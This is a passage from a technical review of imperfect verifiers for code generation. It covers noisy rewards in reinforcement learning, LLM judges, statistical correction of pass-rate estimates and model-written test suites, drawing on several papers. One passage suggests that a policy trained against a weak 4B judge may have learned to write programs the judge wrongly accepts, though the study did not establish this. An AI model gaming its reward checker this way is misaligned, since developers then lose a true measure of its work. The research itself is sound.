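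To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly changed some of the test results. They ran each setting five times. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems on the first attempt.

| r | f | r − f | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
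| 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The results change direction near zero, as predicted. Training lasted only two passes through the data, so the experiment can't confirm that noisy rewards eventually lead to the same accuracy as clean ones.

Two of the settings have the same discrimination, 0.3. The strict checker, which accepted 30% of the correct programs and no wrong ones, did slightly better than the lenient one, which accepted every correct program and 70% of the wrong ones. The low pass rate may explain this. If every problem had a pass rate of 12.8% and programs were sampled in groups of eight, as in the experiment, the average gap in advantage would be about 0.75 for the strict checker and 0.60 for the lenient one. Accepting wrong programs does less damage once most programs are correct. Rad and colleagues predict that, late in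 training, the share of wrong programs shrinks faster if the checker never rejects a correct one.

The theory's main weakness, when applied to language-model verifiers, is that it treats all wrong programs alike. In the experiment, every wrong program had the same chance of acceptance, whatever its mistake. A real verifier may always accept one kind of mistake. If the example verifier accepted every program that overlooked lists of negative numbers, those programs would earn a reward 100% of the time and correct ones 95% of the time. Training would then favour programs with that mistake over correct ones, even though r − f is positive overall.

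#### Language models in place of tests

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, replaced test execution with language models during training. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 MBPP problems, each with three tests. The judge model read a program and a test and predicted whether the program would pass, and its predictions determined the reward. They measured progress by running the tests for 90 other problems, and the score below is essentially the average share of tests passed.

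| Source of rewards in training | Highest score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B as judge | 0.704 | 0.652 |
| Qwen3 30B as judge | 0.871 | 0.869 |
| Real tests | 0.900 | 0.884 |

Before training, the model scored 0.487. Both judges had recall above 90%. The smaller judge had slightly higher recall than the larger one but lower precision. Its F1 was between about 0.72 and 0.85, which might look respectable in a benchmark table.

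With the 4B judge, the score peaked early and then fell while the rewards from the judge kept rising. This would happen if the model learned to write programs that the judge wrongly accepts, but Plesner and colleagues did not establish that it did.

The comparison can't show that low precision caused the worse result. Plesner and colleagues trained only one model with each judge, so chance may account for some of the gap. They also measured each judge on the programs of the model it was training. Since the 4B judge's model wrote fewer correct programs, that judge's precision would have been lower even if both judges had the same r and f. Testing both judges on one shared set of programs would show whether the difference in precision came from the judges or from the programs. These judges also had an easier task than most verifiers, because they saw the tests and the expected outputs.

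False rejections can also hold back training. Plesner and colleagues cite work by Xu and colleagues in which training on mathematics improved when a small model rechecked answers that a rule-based checker had rejected.

#### How much noise training tolerates

Plesner and colleagues also ran the real tests and deliberately corrupted some of the results. In their main experiment, they chose a share of the groups at random and reversed every test result in them. The average score late in training fell by 0.6 points with 20% of groups reversed, 2.0 points with 30% and 8.4 points with 40%. These estimates are considerably uncertain, and the true loss at 20% could be almost 3 points.

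Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute earlier claims that training tolerates even more noise. One study had reported that a model trained entirely on wrong mathematical answers came within 5% of one trained on correct answers. Zhu and Kang rechecked the supposedly wrong answers using GPT-5 Pro and other methods, and removed the 16% that were correct or could not be ruled out as correct. Training on the rest gave accuracy 8–10% lower than training on correct answers, and no better than rewarding the model only for putting its answer in the right format.

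They found a similar loss with ordinary human errors. In a sample of 600 database questions with reference queries written by people, 62% needed correction. Models trained on the uncorrected sample were 5–12% less accurate than those trained on the corrected one.

The two papers' findings are closer than their titles suggest, since Zhu and Kang measured a loss of only 1.5% with one answer in ten wrong. The papers differ more in the kind of error they studied. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a problem came up, so reversed results tended to cancel out over later rounds. In Zhu and Kang's data, a wrong answer stayed wrong throughout training, so training rewarded the same mistake every time.

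How the errors are grouped also matters. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the results of individual programs at a rate of 10%, the highest score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 when they reversed whole groups. Reversing individual results changes which programs look best within a group, and GRPO trains the model on that comparison.

Neither paper measures how much error training can tolerate from a permissive code verifier. Such a verifier is likely to repeat its verdict on similar programs, so its false acceptances probably resemble Zhu and Kang's lasting errors more than fresh random noise. Developers should therefore be wary of treating 20–30% as a safe error rate for a language-model judge, and should keep running real tests on some programs during training to check whether the true score still rises with the judge's rewards.

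## Reducing false acceptances and correcting for them

A developer with a permissive verifier may want better verdicts on individual programs, so that fewer wrong ones are accepted, or may only want a correct estimate of the overall pass rate, for instance to compare two code generators. If the verifier's error rates are known and stable, a short formula can give that estimate even when the verifier accepts most wrong programs, though it can't identify which programs are wrong.

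### A stricter threshold

If the verifier outputs a probability of "yes", the easiest change is to require a higher probability before accepting. The table shows the effect on the example verifier (r = 0.95, f = 0.60) at a 10% pass rate, assuming two bell curves of equal width with a d′ of 1.39.

| Threshold | r | f | Precision | Programs judged per acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 1.6 |
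| No lean either way | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 3.4 |
| For 50% precision | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 14 |
| For 90% precision | 0.015 | 0.0002 | 0.90 | 600 |

The second threshold removes the permissive bias, but three in four accepted programs are still wrong. Moving the threshold doesn't change d′, so the verifier gets no better at distinguishing correct programs from wrong ones. A stricter threshold raises precision further but lowers recall, which has fallen to 36% by the time precision reaches only 50%.

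Where generating programs takes little compute, needing 14 programs per acceptance may be acceptable. The last row is less believable because it depends on the tails of the bell curves. If one more in every thousand wrong programs scored above that threshold, precision would drop from 0.9 to about 0.6.

### Letting a few judges overrule the rest

When several models judge the same item, the number of votes against it can serve as a score. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, tested this on a task close to code verification: judging whether feedback on a program is valid, rather than whether the program is correct. They had 14 models write a fix and feedback for each of 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. The same models then judged each piece of feedback. People labelled all the feedback from six of the models and found between 86.5% and 95.4% of it valid.

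Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. They showed this bias even though they were prompted to write a short analysis before each verdict. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of invalid feedback (53.5%) but accepted the smallest share of valid feedback (83.8%).

A majority vote rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues then tried a veto, which rejects an item if at least four of the 14 judges call it invalid. The veto rejected 30.9% of the invalid feedback and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. No voting rule could have caught every invalid item, because about a quarter of them were missed by all 14 judges.

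The researchers wanted to estimate the share of valid feedback from each generator. They compared each method's estimates with the human labels and reported the largest error, in percentage points:

| Method | Largest error |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 |
| Majority vote | 4.8 |
| Four-vote veto | 2.8 |
| Regression, no labelled generators | 15.8 |
| Regression, five labelled generators | 1.2 |

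The two voting figures come from repaired data. Before the repair, 9.7% of the judgements were unusable, often because a judge had reworded the feedback it was meant to label, and the majority vote's largest error was 14.8 points. The veto was much less sensitive to unusable judgements because a missing vote doesn't count as an objection.

The veto's error was small even though it accepted 69% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so these false acceptances made up about 5.2% of all items. The veto also wrongly rejected valid feedback amounting to 4.2% of all items, which nearly cancelled out the false acceptances. If only 10% of the items had been valid, a veto with the same error rates would have accepted 72% of all items.

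Jain and colleagues chose four votes because that number worked best on the labelled data. The veto therefore needs human labels too, and it may do worse on new generators.

### Estimating the pass rate from biased verdicts

A more general method corrects the acceptance rate directly. The acceptance rate, s, equals f + π(r − f), and solving for the pass rate gives

π = (s − f) / (r − f).

The example verifier accepts 635 of 1,000 candidates, so the estimate is (0.635 − 0.60) / (0.95 − 0.60) = 0.035 / 0.35 = 0.10, which is the true pass rate.

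Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends the formula for language models that grade answers, and shows that the uncorrected acceptance rate is too high when the pass rate is below f / (f + 1 − r) and too low when the pass rate is above it. For the example verifier this threshold is 92%, so the acceptance rate overstates the pass rate of nearly every generator.

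The weakness of the formula is the division by r − f, which magnifies sampling errors. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the estimate as

[s(1 − s)/n + (1 − π)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + π² r(1 − r)/m₁] / (r − f)²,

where n is the number of new candidates, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled wrong and correct candidates used to measure f and r. Suppose a developer measures the example verifier on 200 wrong and 200 correct candidates, then has it judge 1,000 new ones. The estimate of 10% would have a 95% confidence interval of about ±19 percentage points. Running the test suite on 400 of the new programs would give about ±3 points. The correction is therefore worthwhile mainly for a verifier that discriminates well, with labels that the developer can reuse for several generators.

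Most of the candidates in this example are wrong, so most of the uncertainty comes from f, and labelling more wrong candidates reduces it the most. Lee and colleagues use a small pilot sample to decide how to divide the labelling between correct and wrong candidates.

With too few labels, the corrected estimate can be negative. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to a judge that checked whether recommended titles were in a catalogue. For one catalogue, one of the judge's two error rates was estimated from only three labelled items, and three of the four corrected estimates were negative.

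The regression in the table above applies the same equation to many judges at once. Jain and colleagues used 196 acceptance rates, one for each pairing of a judge and a generator, to estimate 42 unknowns: the share of valid output from each generator, and r and f for each judge. They chose the values that best fit the acceptance rates while staying close to the human labels. Without labels the method does badly, since a high acceptance rate could mean a good generator or a lenient judge.

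The regression matched the veto with one labelled generator, and with five its error fell to 1.2 points. That figure is an average over six tests, each on the one generator left unlabelled, whereas the veto's 2.8 is the largest of six errors. Still, on the unrepaired data, even the regression's worst result with four or more labelled generators was better than the best vote. Labelling the feedback from five of the generators took about 200 person-hours. For code, running a test suite would usually take much less work.

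### When the error rates change between generators

Both the formula and the regression assume that the verifier has the same r and f for every generator. Suppose a developer measures r = 0.95 and f = 0.60 on one generator's programs, then applies the formula to a second generator that also has a pass rate of 10%. If the second generator's mistakes are subtler and the verifier accepts 75% of them, the acceptance rate is 77%. The formula then gives a pass rate of (0.77 − 0.60) / 0.35 = 49%, almost five times the true rate.

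Zhou and colleagues found changes of this size in mathematics, where a verifier can accept a much larger share of a strong generator's wrong answers than of a weak one's. The correction would then make the stronger generator look better than it is.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that the resulting error grows in proportion to 1 / (r − f). He also had two judges grade answers by two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on the question set MMLU-Pro. One judge, Mistral Large, had a discrimination of 0.40 on Gemma's answers and 0.52 on Qwen's in mathematics, and 0.09 and 0.38 in biology. When Fiedler used one set of error rates for both models, one of the corrected comparisons confidently ranked the wrong model as better.

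Fiedler recommends measuring r and f separately for each generator before deciding whether to share them, which reduces the saving in labels. A developer who has labels for each generator anyway can use a steadier method called PPI++. It takes the pass rate among the labelled candidates and adjusts it based on the difference between the acceptance rates on the new and labelled candidates. Because PPI++ doesn't divide by r − f, a weak verifier makes the adjustment less useful but doesn't increase the errors in the same way. In Fiedler's simulations, the method's 95% intervals contained the true difference between two models about as often as they should.

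### Longer reasoning and direct comparison

To judge individual programs more accurately, a verifier needs more information, either from the code or from another source. One way to extract more from the code is to reason at length before answering. Jiang and colleagues tested 26 models on 5,352 pairs of responses, each with one correct and one wrong, so guessing would score 50%. On the code-generation pairs, most models that did not reason at length scored below 60%, including Self-Taught, a 70-billion-parameter model trained as a judge, which scored 57.4%. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller reasoning model, scored 71.2%, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 82.0%.

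These are different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap. Campos and colleagues avoided that problem by testing gpt-oss with and without reasoning, and they also found that reasoning improved discrimination. Jiang and colleagues' models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably score higher.

Showing the judge both programs at once also helped. When ten of the reasoning models scored each program separately on a scale of 1 to 5, between 37% and 60% of the pairs tied. With ties broken at random, QwQ-32B would have picked the correct program 69% of the time, compared with 77% when it saw both. By the same calculation, direct comparison raised accuracy by 3 to 22 percentage points across the ten models. Part of this gain comes from the coarse scale, since a finer score, such as the probability of "yes", would produce fewer ties.

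Swapping the order of the two programs in a comparison changed accuracy by up to 14 points, so it is safer to judge each pair in both orders. Five candidates then need 20 comparisons instead of five separate verdicts. In the 2026 version of the paper, Jiang and colleagues report that renamed variables and misleading comments also made the judges' verdicts unstable.

Jiang and colleagues also ran a stricter test with five attempts at each problem, in which a judge succeeded only if it preferred the correct program to every wrong one. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 82% of the time with programs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 42% of the time with its own.

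A comparison always produces a winner, even if both programs are wrong. At a 10% pass rate, 81% of random pairs contain no correct program. A judge that picks the correct program in 80% of the pairs that contain exactly one would raise the success rate only from 10% to 15%. Comparison can therefore rank candidates, but the developer still needs another check before accepting the winner.

### Running the model's proposed fixes

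Running the code gives a verifier information it can't get by reading. Jin and Chen found that models reject many correct programs when the prompt asks for a fix, and then built a filter that runs those fixes. The filter applies only when a model rejects a program and proposes a corrected version. It runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the task description.

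If both versions pass and give the same outputs, the fix was unnecessary and the filter changes the verdict to "correct". It does the same if the original passes and the fix fails. If the original fails and the fix passes, the filter keeps the rejection. If both fail, the filter uses the benchmark's tests and lets the model judge again up to twice, showing it the failed tests.

Averaged over five models, the error rates changed as follows:

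| Benchmark | Correct programs rejected, before | After | Buggy programs accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 54.8% | 16.3% | 3.7% | 4.6% |
| MBPP | 69.0% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| QuixBugs | 51.0% | 24.0% | 14.5% | 16.5% |

The filter makes a strict verifier more lenient, which reduces false rejections. It can still improve precision, because recall rises by a much larger factor than the false acceptance rate. At a 10% pass rate, the average HumanEval rates would give a precision of 0.58 before filtering and 0.67 after.

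However, the filter relies on the benchmark's own tests, which a developer who needs a verifier may not have. A developer with those tests could run them and accept the programs that pass. On these benchmarks, that should leave almost no false rejections, because the correct programs are the reference solutions. The results therefore show how well running the programs can correct mistaken rejections when good tests exist, but not how well the filter would work with only the tests that GPT-4o writes.

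The programs that a permissive verifier accepts need a further check. If no tests exist for them, a model can try to write some.

### Tests written by models

*Benchmarking Code Verification Strategies with LLMs-as-a-judge*, a 2026 workshop paper, compared the common methods of asking a model whether a program is correct and having it write unit tests. Both performed poorly on harder problems, and combining them consistently worked better than using either alone. Test suites were also more accurate and more varied when the model saw the earlier tests before writing each new one than when it wrote each test independently.

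Using poor tests to select programs can be worse than not selecting at all. *Learning to Solve and Verify* (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B write tests for MBPP and used them to rank several candidate programs. The chosen programs were correct less often than the model's ordinary output, even after the researchers improved the tests with step-by-step reasoning and majority voting.

Tests written by models usually err by rejecting correct programs. A verifier that reads a program tends to accept it unless it finds a fault, but a program passes a test suite only if it satisfies every test. If a model gets the expected output wrong in one test out of ten, and the errors are independent, a correct program passes a suite of ten tests only 35% of the time.

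Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, tested models from the Qwen2.5 family on HumanEval with an extended set of reference tests. They collected 1,560 correct and 904 wrong solutions to the benchmark's 164 problems. The models judged each solution and, separately, wrote a test suite for each problem from its description. The models' test suites accepted only 19–42% of the correct solutions but rejected 94–99.8% of the wrong ones.

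As judges, the same models had F1 scores between 0.74 and 0.90, well above those of their test suites. But accepting every solution in this pool would give an F1 score of 0.78, higher than two of the four models achieved, so F1 exaggerates the advantage of judging over writing tests.

At a low pass rate, however, the test suites can be much more precise than the example verifier. Those written by Qwen2.5-72B, the largest model, accepted 42% of the correct solutions and 3.4% of the wrong ones. With a 10% pass rate, these rates would give a precision of 0.58, compared with 0.15 for the verifier. If the suites and the verifier made independent errors, requiring both to accept a program would raise precision to 0.69, with a recall of 0.40.

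Generating more programs can't make up for this low recall as it can with an ordinary strict verifier, because a faulty suite usually rejects every correct solution to its problem. Only 39% of the suites by Qwen2.5-72B accepted the benchmark's reference solution, but those that did rejected only 1.4% of the other correct solutions. In a separate analysis of Qwen2.5-14B, 70% of the suites ran properly but rejected the reference solution because they tested for the wrong behaviour, such as a miscalculated output.

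Chen and colleagues therefore suggest discarding any suite that rejects a program already known to be correct. Across seven models, this cut the rejection rate for correct solutions from 58–95% to about 5% or less, but only 5–39% of the suites survived. Repairing a suite, by replacing each wrong expected output with what the known-correct program returns, is often better. For Qwen2.5-14B, this raised the share of usable suites from 21% to 69%, and the repaired suites still caught about 95% of the wrong solutions. The model chose inputs that exposed wrong solutions but often miscalculated the expected outputs.

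Both remedies need a correct program, which is often what the developer is trying to find. They suit cases where one already exists, such as rewriting working code or building a training set from solved problems. Most models in the study are also fairly old, and they wrote each test suite in one attempt without reasoning first. Reasoning narrowed the gap between judging and test writing for a Claude Opus model but did not improve GPT-5.1's test writing.

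Much newer models lean the same way when they write complete checking programs. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a program for each of 222 tasks that accepts every valid solution and rejects invalid ones. Only 47 of the tasks involve code changes. The others involve calling software tools or operating simulated services such as a bank's. They tested 36 configurations, each a model combined with the software that runs it as an agent, and all 36 were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones.

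Using the same agent software, 19 models wrote verifiers that accepted between 21% and 70% of the valid solutions and rejected between 79% and 96% of the invalid ones. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, wrote verifiers that accepted 67% of the valid solutions and rejected 95% of the invalid ones. On the code tasks, the 19 models' verifiers accepted an average of 40% of the valid solutions.

In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, at least 88% of each model's false rejections came from verifiers that rejected every solution to their task. In one banking task, GPT-6 Astra's list of permitted operations left out a harmless query that the task allowed, so its verifier rejected all nine valid solutions.

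The agents could test their verifiers before submitting them, but this did not expose the mistake in the cases the researchers inspected. Some agents tried only solutions that their faulty rule allowed, and others never got any valid solution to pass. More reasoning effort barely helped GPT-6 Astra. Its overall score, which is essentially r − f, rose by 0.5 points with one agent program and fell by 1.3 with another.

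Yin and colleagues suggest testing a verifier on several different valid solutions and tracing each of its rules back to the task description. They have not measured how much this would help.

### Choosing by cost and pass rate

The right verifier depends on how harmful each kind of error is and how many candidates are correct. The next table gives the number of errors in 1,000 verdicts for the example verifier and its strict mirror image (r = 0.40, f = 0.05), weighting both kinds of error equally.

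| Pass rate | Example verifier | Mirror image | Accept everything | Reject everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 545 | 105 | 900 | 100 |
| 50% | 325 | 325 | 500 | 500 |
| 90% | 105 | 545 | 100 | 900 |

If false acceptances and false rejections are equally bad, the strict verifier does far better than the permissive one when few candidates are correct, and far worse when most are. But when only 10% of candidates are correct, rejecting everything does at least as well as either verifier, and when 90% are correct, so does accepting everything.

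The best choice changes when the two kinds of error are not equally harmful. At a 10% pass rate, the strict verifier is the best of the four options if a false rejection is between about 1.1 and 9 times as harmful as a false acceptance. Between 9 and 72 times, the permissive verifier is best. Below about 1.1 times, rejecting everything is best, and above 72 times, accepting everything is best.

If the verifier outputs a calibrated probability p that a program is correct, the developer can set the threshold directly. Accepting the program costs (1 − p) times the cost of a false acceptance on average, and rejecting it costs p times the cost of a false rejection. Accepting is therefore cheaper when

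p > cost of a false acceptance / (cost of a false acceptance + cost of a false rejection).

If a false acceptance does four times as much harm as a false rejection, the developer should accept a program only when its probability of being correct is at least 0.8. That probability must match the current pass rate, though. If a score of 0.8 was accurate when half the candidates were correct, a program with that score has a 31% chance of being correct when only 10% are correct, and the developer should reject it.

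False rejections matter little when the system can easily generate another program, which favours a strict threshold. They matter a lot when each candidate takes hours of computing or a person has to investigate every rejection. False acceptances matter little if a full test suite will run on the accepted programs anyway. At a 10% pass rate, the example verifier would then save 36.5% of the test runs and lose 5% of the correct programs. A verifier with its two error rates swapped would save 91.5% of the runs but lose 60% of the correct programs.
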